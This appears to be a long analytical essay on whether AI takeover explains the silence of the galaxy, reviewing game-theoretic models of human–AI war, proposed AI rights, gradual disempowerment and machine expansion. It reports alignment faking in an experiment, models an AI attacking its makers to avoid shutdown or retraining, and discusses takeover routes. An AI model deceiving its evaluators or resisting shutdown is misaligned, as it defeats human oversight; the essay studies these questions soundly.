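In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) considers information failures especially likely between humans and an AI with broadly human abilities. Such a system's abilities are hard to measure and its inner workings are hard to interpret, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Unlike generals, makers can copy their opponent and run tests on it, but this helps only if it behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which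 Anthropic deliberately produced a version of its model Claude with unwanted goals. The system reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned with its developers' goals until it had passed all its evaluations.

Indivisible stakes seem less important. Makers and machines can share energy or computers in any proportion. Whether a machine keeps running looks harder to divide, but its makers could run it half the time, or shut it down and keep a copy to restart later. Fearon doubted that indivisibility explains many wars, because the parties can usually offer compensation or draw lots. But a machine that agreed to a temporary shutdown would have to trust its makers to switch it back on. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that wars over supposedly indivisible stakes happen because the parties can't trust each other to keep such agreements, which makes them another form of the commitment problem.

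### The commitment problem

Imagine two periods, each with a good worth 1 to divide. The makers would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war today. By the second period the machines will have improved so much that the makers' chance will be only 0.1. A war costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on. By fighting now, the makers can expect

$$2 \times 0.7 - 0.1 = 1.3$$

If they keep the peace, the most they can get in the first period is the whole good, worth 1. In the second period the machines could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so they will concede at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth no more to the makers than

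$$1 + 0.2 = 1.2$$

So the makers attack, even though the machines have done nothing hostile and would hand over all of the first good to prevent it.

Both sides could do better than war. If the machines gave up the first good and promised the makers 0.4 of the second, the makers would receive 1.4, more than the 1.3 they expect from war. The machines would keep 0.6, more than the 0.5 they expect from fighting now. But once the second period arrives, the machines can get 0.8 by fighting, so they have no reason to settle for 0.6. The makers foresee this, and war happens because the machines cannot make a binding promise to concede more than 0.2. If they could bind themselves to concede 0.4, both sides would choose peace.

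The result depends on how fast the balance of power changes. If the makers' later chance were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the machines would concede up to 0.5, and peace could be worth 1.5 to the makers. Heavier losses from war also favour peace. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, war now would be worth 1.2 to the makers and peace up to 1.3.

In the original example, the makers start the war and probably win it. If every civilisation fought on these terms, 70% of the makers would survive and the majority claim would be false. However, makers with a longer future at stake might fight at worse odds. Suppose there are ten periods instead of two, and the makers' chance of winning is 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the rest. Fighting at once is worth 3.9 to them and peace is worth at most 2, so they would attack knowing that they would probably lose. The majority claim therefore depends a good deal on when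 the makers notice what is happening, since they will probably win if they notice early but may have no better option than a fight they expect to lose if they notice late.

Goldstein expects power shifts to be a particular problem with AI because its capabilities may increase suddenly. He also thinks humans and AIs may lack focal points, which are limits that both sides find obvious without negotiating them. For example, two human armies can more easily agree to use no poison gas than to use a moderate amount, because "none" is an obvious place to stop. To reduce the danger, he proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their improvement, designing AI systems to resemble humans and letting them take part in democratic institutions.

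The cap would address the commitment problem directly, and makers are unusually well placed to impose one. A country that fears a rising neighbour usually can't stop it from growing, but makers build the machines and could decline to improve them. But the makers are many companies and governments. Each gains from having a better machine, while most of the danger falls on everyone else, so each has a reason to break the cap.

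### Whether rights could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can either hold back or attack, which means trying to permanently disempower or destroy the other. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack, because it stops the AI from pursuing its goals. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for each player.

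| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the humans do, the AIs do better by attacking. If the humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000, and if the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 instead of nothing. The humans are in the same position. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

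Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides towards this result by treating an AI as property. The owner may delete or retrain it at will, with the state's backing. Threatening the AI with punishment achieves little, because it already expects to lose everything.

The conclusion depends on a surprise attack being worth more than peace. If an attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do better to hold back as long as it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model is therefore better for testing remedies than for showing that war is likely.

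They reject giving AIs a right not to be switched off or deleted. Such a right takes as much from humans as it gives to AIs, so humans would have a reason to withdraw it later. It would also work only in some versions of the game. In their example, humans go on exploiting AIs but treat them well enough to make obedience better than rebellion. With the numbers in the table, humans could give up 1,500 of their 5,000, and both sides would accept the result. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, no such arrangement would work, because AIs would need at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans would be left with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

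Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce a series of small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have gained more than the 5,000 that a surprise attack would bring.

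Trade would also change the two-period example. Suppose the makers can still offer services in the second period, and peaceful trade adds 0.3 to the total to be divided. The machines could still expect 0.8 from war, so they could now concede up to 0.5 and be no worse off than if they fought. Peace would then be worth up to 1.5 to the makers, compared with 1.3 for attacking. If the makers could get all of the gain from trade, any gain above 0.1 would make peace better for them than attacking.

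Some evidence from human history suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. All of this evidence comes from people dealing with other people, so it may not apply to AIs whose abilities double every few months.

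Contract rights do not guarantee cooperation. If either side expects the other to attack, its best choice is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AIs rights before they become dangerous, to signal that humans intend to cooperate. Critics who think law merely reflects who holds power might doubt that this signal would change much. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges, police and companies mostly follow the law, so changing it would change how millions of people treat AIs.

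### When makers have little left to offer

Machines have reason to keep trading with their makers only while the makers can supply something useful, and this may not last. Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal would fail once AIs no longer had a use for human labour and resources, but they think that, because of comparative advantage, this could take much longer than people expect.

They illustrate comparative advantage with a tax lawyer called Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is better at the job, but doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work, so she hires Betty. Similarly, the machine that looks for primes might save its computing power for mathematics by paying humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better.

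This only works if humans don't use up whatever the machine is short of. A machine that lacks chips can trade food and energy to people. But if it lacks energy, every person it keeps alive would reduce its supply, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take the power stations and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage explains why trading with someone is better than having nothing to do with them, but not why it is better than conquest. If Alice could take over Betty's office and install a machine there that did the accounts for $50, she would gain nothing by hiring Betty. Machines that could replace their makers with more machines would compare the profits of trade with the value of everything the makers own, minus the cost of taking it. The makers would be safe only if trade were worth more.

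The model in which 1,667 exchanges outweigh an attack also assumes that an exchange in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later gains less would, in general, simply require more exchanges. That is not always so. If each exchange counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth no more than 3,000:

$$\frac{3}{1 - 0.999} = 3{,}000$$

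For the total to exceed 5,000, each exchange must be worth more than 99.94% as much as the one before. The same calculation applies if the players are perfectly patient but each exchange carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that trade will then end for good. Their numbers are only schematic, so this does not refute the proposal, but it does mean that peace requires either patience and a durable relationship, or gains from each exchange that are large compared with the prize for attacking.

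A known end date is worse still, because if both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would want to attack just before it. Expecting this, each would want to attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model requires an indefinite future. If both sides could predict when the makers would become obsolete, war could therefore break out long before then.

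The rights might also make a later war more dangerous. An AI with property could use it to buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed to cooperate, and humans would then have lost any chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as not improving itself without human oversight, with heavy penalties for breaking them. They argue that the risk is worth taking because war with a dangerous AI would be almost certain without rights. That is true within their model, but someone who doubts that war is the default has less reason to accept the risk.

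### Who would win

An early war would favour the makers, who own the computers, power stations and factories and can disconnect a weak system before it becomes a threat. Later, a superintelligence might be able to overwhelm them at almost no risk to itself. Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on the long period in between, when either side could win. They cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers put the probability that humans lose control of future AI, with extinction or a similarly bad result, at about 19%. This figure is an opinion about humanity's future and does not measure how often civilisations in general meet this fate.

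The two sides may be less united than in these models. Machines could have different goals from one another, and some could side with the makers against a dangerous machine. Some makers might support the dangerous machine because it had promised them power over their rivals. Salib and Goldstein point out that two groups of humans who each controlled an obedient AI could still fight each other. That would be a war between makers, even if AI destroyed their civilisation in the process.

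Both sides could perish if the machines killed their makers before learning to manage without them. Machines need people to run power stations, dig up metals and make replacement chips, at least until they have robots that can do this work. A machine with good judgement would wait until then. But a machine might attack sooner if it expected its makers to shut it down soon, or if it overestimated its own abilities.

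The makers could also destroy the machines even while losing a war to them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if the machines attacked, which would hurt the machines much more than it would hurt humans. The machines would then have more to lose from a war, so a peaceful deal would be easier to reach. A device that threatened the whole planet would give them even more to lose, but a false alarm could then destroy everyone.

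Fearon's model gives some reason to think that such wars would be rare. If the sides are equally likely to win and each would lose the equivalent of half the value in dispute by fighting, both would prefer any compromise to war. Mutual destruction would best fit the silence claim, since no machines would be left to spread, but it is also the outcome both sides have the strongest reasons to avoid.

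## How makers could give way without a war

A civilisation's makers could also disappear without a war. They might hand their world over to machines, gradually lose influence over it, have too few children, or become partly mechanical. In each case, an astronomer looking thousands of years later might find technology, perhaps still running, but none of the beings who first built it.

| Ending | What happens to the makers | Who resists | What remains |
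|---|---|---|---|
| War with the machines | They die or lose power by force | The makers | The victorious machines, or ruins |
| Replacement | They die out or live on as a minority | Perhaps nobody | A civilisation of machines |
| Gradual loss of influence | They live on without power, or starve | Some of them, perhaps too late | Economies and states that machines run |
| Falling birth rates | They dwindle over centuries | Nobody | Machines, running or idle |
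| Merger | They become partly or wholly machine | Those who refuse to merge | Hybrids or minds running as software |

### Replacement

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) argues that most intelligence in the universe is probably already artificial. Sunlike stars with rocky planets could have formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the oldest civilisations would have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago in the Milky Way. Dick also assumes that a technological civilisation can last much longer than the century or so that ours has lasted. Because culture changes far faster than biology, over such periods it should produce minds that biology could not.

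Dick attributes this to what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that a society will improve intelligence wherever it can. Knowledge brings advantages, and a society that turns them down puts itself at risk. On his rough timetable, a civilisation is biological for its first century of high technology, may consist partly of hybrids for the next several centuries, and is almost certainly postbiological after a thousand years. If civilisations last a billion years, only one in a million would still be in its biological stage.

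That figure depends on how long civilisations last. If they lasted 10,000 years, one in ten would still be biological, and if they lasted 100 to 200 years, as Garrett proposed, hardly any would get past the hybrid stage. Dick therefore assumes the long survival that Garrett denied in 2024, so their arguments cannot both describe the typical civilisation.

The writers Dick relies on disagree about how the change would happen. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway wrote in 1966 that highly intelligent automata would completely dominate any society that built them, unless it kept them stupid and regularly destroyed them or wiped their memories. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to usurp humanity, but thought people could be proud of them as descendants. The inventor Ray Kurzweil imagined people willingly having their brains scanned and living on as software. The physicist Frank Tipler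 expected machines as intelligent as humans, but not necessarily a takeover. Only MacGowan and Ordway's version clearly involves a struggle, but three of the four end with machines as the leading intelligence.

Dick admits that nobody has a reliable theory of how cultures evolve, so he extrapolates from trends on Earth. He also grants that Moravec and Kurzweil may underestimate moral resistance to replacing a species, but he expects that resistance to weaken with time. I also have a doubt about the "peril" in his principle, because it seems to come from rivals.

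 A world under a single government could decide against building better minds without falling behind anyone.

Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) reach a similar conclusion from progress in computing in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*. They note that brain size is a poor guide to ability. African elephants have more than twice as many neurons as humans, while a bee can navigate, communicate and build with about a million. Good programming may therefore matter as much as raw capacity. They expect computers eventually to "replace" humanity while other life on Earth perhaps carries on as before, and suggest that electronic successors elsewhere might communicate in ways we cannot detect. They do not explain what would happen to the people. They write that the new computers might solve humanity's problems, but also quote Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could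 end the human race.

Air & Space Magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* presents Shostak's view that the biological stage of a technological species is a mere blip. It also presents the objection that machines can become only as smart as their designers. AlphaZero, a program that Gale and colleagues describe, is evidence against that objection. Starting with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, it played itself millions of times and beat human masters with strategies its programmers had not known. Board games are a narrow test, but they show that designers' own abilities do not set a fixed limit on what their machines can do.

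In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2015) thinks people disagree mostly about how fast machines are advancing, and much less about the direction. Even if he is right, makers can fall behind their machines and survive. Dick's definition of a postbiological universe requires only that most intelligence be artificial, which leaves room for a biological minority.

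### Loss of influence by degrees

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower route in 2025, which they called gradual disempowerment. It begins in the economy, where businesses replace people with machines as the machines become better at more kinds of work, first for labour and then for decisions. People lose their wages and their influence over what the economy produces. Meanwhile, machines supply more of the culture, including the stories and arguments from which people learn what to want, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses.

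A government also has less reason to keep its citizens reasonably content once machines do the work it relied on them for. Officials let AI systems run more of the administration, which may become very efficient while citizens lose any control over it. The same systems give the state more influence over culture, so people find it harder to organise opposition. Each change makes the others easier, and Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and worldwide. It might even end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well.

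Makers could gradually lose control even if every machine does what its owner wants. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss as unintentional, with no single agent or event behind it. The lack of a single cause also helps explain why the makers might not fight. In the bargaining model, they attack when they foresee a large, sudden loss of power, but when the loss is gradual, no single step may seem worth a war.

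In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people would not be so passive. He complains that such accounts include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow them down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over the use of AI, and some opponents have tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than weavers could. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

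Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop industrialisation, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution briefly but expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. The conflict might also be among humans rather than between makers and machines. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, opposing people who have lost their work or freedom to it.

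The British monarchy shows how rulers can lose power while keeping its outward forms. The tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he does not decide how much it collects or how the money is spent. Earlier monarchs lost some of their power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and an invasion drove out James II in 1688. Later monarchs, having seen what could happen to those who resisted, gave up most of what remained without a fight. Other gradual losses of power may also depend on a few violent defeats.

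Others question how likely this process is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts such outcomes at about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to machines that share human aims might be an improvement. People might also be able to deal with problems as they appear, which is harder with a sudden takeover.

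Ownership could also protect people. If they owned the machines, they could live on the profits and pay AI advisers to look after their interests. But ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. If people with no chance of a job lost their shares, they could not earn the money back, as a worker who loses her savings can.

*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* is much more pessimistic, predicting that people will keep granting AI more power and will probably not survive long afterwards. Powerlessness alone would not kill them, since a rich machine economy could feed a few billion people at little cost. Whether it would do so depends on the goals of the machines or of the institutions they run.

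### Falling birth rates

The makers could disappear without AI causing it. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) mainly proposes that intelligent species stop having enough children to replace themselves. In Dougan's account, this happens when a species reaches the top of its food chain, keeps more of its infants alive, learns to control reproduction, and becomes comfortable enough that children compete with other attractive ways to spend a life. The same paper is the source of the circular argument about machine consciousness discussed in connection with Garrett.

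The evidence comes from humans, whose worldwide average fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to stay level. The United Nations expects 1.8 in 2100. Dougan expects 1.5 by then and eventually 1.35, when the population would shrink by about 1.5% a year. It would fall to ten million around 2549 and to 10,000 around 3002. If fertility settled at 0.6 instead, the population would reach 10,000 by 2434.

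These dates follow from the assumed birth rates, but those rates would have to hold for centuries and in every community. If a community of one million people kept growing by 1% a year from 2084, when Dougan expects the world's population to peak, it would number about 100 million by 2549, ten times Dougan's figure for the whole world. Evolution would favour such groups, along with any inherited tendency to want children. Dougan considers a recovery possible but sees no evidence for one, and expects people to reject cloning and similar remedies on ethical grounds. The proposal can explain the silence only if almost every species declines in the same way.

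The machines might keep working after the last person dies. Dougan expects them to stop because nobody will need them, but a thermostat goes on controlling the heating in an empty house until something breaks. A shrinking, ageing population would also have good reason to build machines that could run and repair themselves, so its machines might be unusually well prepared to keep running without people.

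AI could also contribute to the decline without any hostility. Jedlička describes a study in which young children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. He suggests that some people may come to prefer AI companions to human ones. He does not connect this with birth rates, but if enough people made that choice, the population could shrink.

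### Merger

If makers and machines merged, there would be no separate sides to fight. Makers who connected their brains to computers might also keep up with machines that would otherwise overtake them. Dick includes such hybrids in his timetable, although he treats them as a transition. Gale and colleagues think that humans may move into electronics or "some hybrid combination".

Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, describe postbiological evolution as a change in how evolution works, in which a civilisation deliberately alters itself and passes on the results instead of depending on natural selection. They do not think this requires abandoning living tissue, and for their purposes it hardly matters whether the civilisation's members have computers or are computers.

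Garrett doubts that a superintelligence would gain anything from being attached to a biological body. It might therefore refuse to merge with its makers, but they could begin merging with machines before a superintelligence exists. Their biological parts could then become less important with each generation, with no clear point at which the original species ended.

If the scan in Kurzweil's uploading destroys the brain, even the number of deaths is uncertain, because it depends on whether the resulting software is the same person or only a copy. If it is only a copy, a whole civilisation could kill itself voluntarily while believing that it had become immortal. The machines and empty cities would look the same as if everyone had survived as software.

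### Which endings support the majority claim

The majority claim is about destruction in conflict, so applying it requires a rule for borderline cases. A reasonable rule is to count an ending if the machines used force to overcome makers who were trying to stop them. A state run by AI that crushed a revolt and then let its citizens starve would count, even if those citizens had gradually and peacefully lost power over the previous century. It would not count if they starved without anyone noticing the danger in time to resist.

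Suppose 10,000 civilisations build advanced AI, and a thousand years later the makers are gone or powerless in 9,000 of them. If machines took over by force in 4,000 and the makers gave way peacefully in the other 5,000, the claim that most such civilisations are destroyed by conflict with their AI is false. Dick and Rees may be right that biological intelligence rarely stays in charge for long, but evidence that makers disappear does not show that machines destroyed them in a conflict. Peaceful endings also leave fewer civilisations that could be destroyed by war, because makers who have already merged with their machines or died out can no longer lose to them.

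How much these explanations compete with war depends on timing. Even Dougan's fastest population decline takes about four centuries, while Garrett expects AI to destroy civilisations within two. If Garrett is right about the speed, falling birth rates would mostly affect makers who had already survived their machines. Gradual disempowerment and merger could begin as soon as capable AI exists, so they are more serious alternatives to war as explanations of how makers usually end.

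## Whether victorious machines would be visible

The main objection to the silence claim is that victorious machines should be easy to notice. If they killed their makers for space and energy, they would presumably keep seeking both, and nearly all of the galaxy's space and energy lies beyond their home planet.

### How the objection developed

The objection circulated on blogs and forums long before Garrett published his paper. On 1 November 2010, XiXiDu (2010), a user of the forum LessWrong, put it to the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the dangers of AI, in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. XiXiDu argued that if life is not unique to Earth, even one other technological civilisation in the observable universe should leave traces. XiXiDu was thinking especially of "paper-clippers", imaginary AIs that turn everything within reach into paperclips because they have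 no other goal. Nobody has seen any such traces, so XiXiDu suggested that unfriendly AI might not be the most dangerous risk.

Four days later the researcher Katja Grace published a blog post called "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters". A light cone here is the region that something can reach without travelling faster than light. A machine that consumes its whole light cone has expanded as far as physics permits, so it cannot be what prevents expansion.

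Hanson wrote that some disaster may lie ahead of humanity, but added in parentheses that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". His remark prompted a 2012 LessWrong post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means unfriendly AI), apparently by Gregory Lewis, who put the same text on his own website as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). Lewis argues that an unfriendly AI is itself a form of expanding, lasting life, which is what the Great Filter is supposed to stop. If such AIs had destroyed many civilisations, we should see them spreading, or they should already have destroyed us.

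Lewis does not conclude that AI is safe. Even if intelligent life is so rare that we would see no other civilisations anyway, each civilisation might have only one chance in ten of surviving its own AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied in the comments that his colleagues had always thought unfriendly AI made the empty sky harder to explain. Another commenter asked who had ever seriously held the opposite view, and the best examples anyone found were the futurist George Dvorsky and a list of possible explanations on Wikipedia. Bailey and Garrett have since defended that view at length.

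### What it would take to spread

The best-known physical case for expansion is *Eternity in Six Hours*, by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, which concerns travel between galaxies. According to a commenter on the 2014 LessWrong post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, its main result is that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch 40 probes to every galaxy humanity could ever reach, with the extra probes sent in case some failed.

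A sceptic in the same discussion calculated that six hours of the Sun's total output equals about 15 billion years of humanity's current energy use. Collecting it would require an enormous swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The probes would weigh only grams, yet they would have to survive for millions of years and then build an industry from whatever they found. These are fair reasons to doubt that anyone could do it, but the sceptic also noted that such a swarm would glow in the infrared, so machines that built one should be among the easiest to find.

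Spreading within one galaxy takes far less. Sergey Ivliev, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, imagines a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its energy of motion is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^{6})^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{13} \text{ joules}$$

which is about what sunlight delivers to one square kilometre of collector near Earth in nine hours. This leaves out the energy wasted at launch and any means of stopping, so the real cost could be many times higher. It would still be small for an industry that covered a planet.

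At 1% of the speed of light, a probe crosses 100 light-years in 10,000 years and the disc of the Milky Way in about ten million, or 0.1% of the galaxy's age. About 10,000 star systems lie within the first 100 light-years, so launching one probe a year would take 10,000 years to send one to each. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, Ivliev estimates that there would be between a million and a billion probes after a few million years.

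Whether we would notice depends on what the machines did when they arrived. Any machine that runs on starlight must eventually give off the same energy as heat, mostly in the infrared. Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which searched images from NASA's WISE telescope for galaxies where machines had converted much of the starlight into heat, and found no obvious case. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) quotes the astronomer Jason Wright as saying that the team had not yet separated dusty galaxies from those with hardly any dust. Dust also glows in the infrared, so a modest glow would be suspicious only in a galaxy with almost no dust. The survey therefore counts against machines that use most of a galaxy's light, but hardly at all against machines that use a thousandth of it.

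### Machines that travel almost as fast as light

Several people answered Lewis by saying that fast machines would give almost no warning. We can see a distant machine society only once its light arrives, and machines travelling nearly as fast as light would arrive soon afterwards. Suppose some set out across the Milky Way, a distance of 100,000 light-years, at 0.999 of the speed of light. Their light takes 100,000 years to cross, while the machines take

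$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.999} \approx 100{,}100 \text{ years}$$

Anyone on the far side would have about 100 years between the first possible sighting and the machines' arrival. If the machines travelled more slowly, the warning would be much longer.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years | Warning on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million years | 9.9 million years |
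| 10% | 1 million years | 900,000 years |
| 50% | 200,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 90% | 111,000 years | 11,000 years |
| 99% | 101,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 99.9% | 100,100 years | 100 years |

The reply needs speeds near the bottom of the table, where the engineering is hardest. At 99.9% of light speed, a 10-kilogram probe has about 400,000 times as much kinetic energy as at 1%. That energy equals nearly two weeks of humanity's present energy use. A speck of dust weighing a millionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of about half a tonne of TNT. The probe would also be hard to stop. One commenter suggested braking in the destination planet's magnetic field, but someone pointed out that such a field pushes a moving charge sideways without slowing it down.

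Even if machines can travel that fast, their speed explains only why we don't see them coming, not why they aren't already here. On Dick's timetable, the Milky Way's first civilisations could have appeared four to five billion years ago, which leaves enough time for at least 40,000 successive crossings of the galaxy. Defenders of the reply say that nobody would be left to ask the question on a planet the machines had reached, just as nobody observes a giant asteroid that has already killed everyone. That is true, but if machines had been filling galaxies for billions of years, most civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived long ago, while plenty of space was still untouched, and humanity would be a very late exception.

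The machines would also have to keep expanding beyond their own galaxy. If they stopped at its edge, astronomers in other galaxies could go on seeing their waste heat for as long as they produced it. The reply does not depend on conflict either. As one of its defenders noted, the sky would look just as empty if every civilisation had survived its AI and sent out friendly machines at the same speed.

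### Machines that want nothing from other stars

Hanson suggested in 2010 calling an AI "unambitious" if its values give it no use for the rest of the universe. Such an AI could kill its makers and never expand into space. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* describes a machine instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It puts everybody into a state of artificial bliss, finds a way to blow up the Sun early, and then shuts down because its task is complete.

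Another commenter thought the machine might not stop there. To be as certain as possible of success, it has a reason to send probes back to check that the Sun is still destroyed. So a machine with a goal confined to one planet will stay at home only if it also stops when it is nearly sure of success.

There are some reasons to expect victorious machines to stay in their home solar system. Designers worried about safety would probably give early AIs narrow, local goals, and the makers of AI weapons would have little reason to give them goals involving other solar systems. A round trip to a star four light-years away would also take 800 years at 1% of light speed, so a fast-thinking machine with a job at home would gain very little from going there for energy.

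Whether the machine would be visible may depend even more on why it killed its makers. Garrett's superintelligence might kill them because they use space and energy, and the same motive would probably lead it to expand beyond its solar system. A machine that killed its makers because they were about to switch it off may not want more space and energy, but it might still want outposts to protect itself from whoever else is out there.

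All this makes unambitious machines plausible, but the silence requires them almost every time. If *n* machine societies have arisen near enough for us to notice, and each independently has a chance *a* of spreading visibly, the probability that none does is

$$(1 - a)^n$$

If each of 100 machine societies had a 1% chance of spreading visibly, the chance that none did would be about 37%, so an empty sky would not be very surprising. With 10,000 societies, the chance would be practically zero. For at least an even chance of seeing nothing, each society's chance of spreading would have to be below about one in 14,000.

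The calculation assumes that the machines' choices are independent, and they may not be. If some law of physics makes travel between stars impossible, it stops all of them, but a preference for staying at home depends on who built each machine and what they were trying to do. If nearly all the machines had that preference, conflict would explain part of the silence by removing makers who might have settled other worlds. The machines' goals would explain the rest.

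### Limits on growth

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed that rapid growth destroys the civilisations that attempt it, so the ones that last grow slowly or not at all. Arithmetic supports the first part of this proposal. A society that began with the resources of one star and doubled its needs every century would need all of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars after about 3,700 years. Even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the society could not reach new stars fast enough and would have to slow down or collapse long before it had used them all.

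However, a society can survive by slowing its growth, and even slow growth would fill a galaxy that is ten billion years old. This reply explains the silence only if nearly every lasting society stops growing or grows too little for us to detect. A machine society might find it easier to stop than its makers did if it has no children to house. But it would also have more time to spread, because machines can survive journeys that would take hundreds of generations of biological travellers.

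Geoffrey Landis offered a model with weaker assumptions, in which colonists can travel only so far and each colony has a limited chance of founding others. If that chance is below a certain threshold, settlement dies out in places and leaves large empty regions. Earth could lie in one of these regions even if many civilisations expanded. One critic on LessWrong doubts that colonies would make their choices independently. A civilisation that could reliably pass its aims on to its colonies could keep spreading where others failed, and self-copying machines seem better able to do that than biological families. An empty region around Earth also wouldn't hide colonies beyond it that use a lot of energy.

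A commenter on Lewis's post proposed a stricter limit. Advanced technology depends on a vast network of mines, factories and specialised skills, and the smallest version that can sustain itself may be too big to fit in any starship. If so, the limit would apply to every civilisation and would confine makers and machines equally, so the sky would be silent whether or not they had fought.

### Machines that see no point in expansion

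The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that as civilisations become too complicated for their members to manage, they hand more of their large decisions to AI. If people want to settle the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI adviser may advise against it. The AI does not need to harm anyone, so Popov's argument competes with the claim that conflict with AI explains the silence more than it supports it.

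Ivliev accepts that AI might reject grand gestures but thinks it would still want backups. He reduces the choice to an inequality, in which a civilisation should send probes if

$$pV > c$$

Here *V* is the value it places on its own survival and knowledge, *p* is the chance over a billion years of a disaster that would destroy everything in one place, and *c* is the cost of the probes. Because *c* is so small, almost any concern for survival would justify the expense.

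The inequality leaves out the chance that a backup fails, and it treats probes as harmless to the society that sends them. They may not be. An order sent to a colony 100 light-years away takes 100 years to arrive, and the sender has to wait at least another century to find out whether the colony obeyed. By then the colony might have changed its goals or become stronger than its parent. A singleton has no rivals and might prefer not to create any. With *q* for the chance that a backup works and *h* for the expected harm from colonies that turn hostile, the condition becomes

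$$pqV > c + h$$

and cheap probes no longer settle the question.

Carl Sagan and William Newman gave a related warning that self-copying probes could infect the galaxy. Ivliev answers that a careful civilisation could limit how often its probes copy themselves, or send probes that cannot copy themselves at all. His strongest point against Popov's explanation of the silence is that advanced societies need not share the same values, so even if most decline to expand, a small minority may choose to.

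Two proposals for what machines might do instead have the same problem. John Smart suggested that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards denser and more efficient computing. Under the aestivation hypothesis, they lie dormant until the universe is colder, when each calculation will take less energy. Either kind of society could still send out a few probes, and a dormant one would have an obvious reason to post guards.

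### Machines that spread quietly

Ivliev thinks the machines that do expand would be hard to see. Their probes would be small, spend most of their time switched off, communicate rarely and use little of the material around them. The infrared survey does not rule this out.

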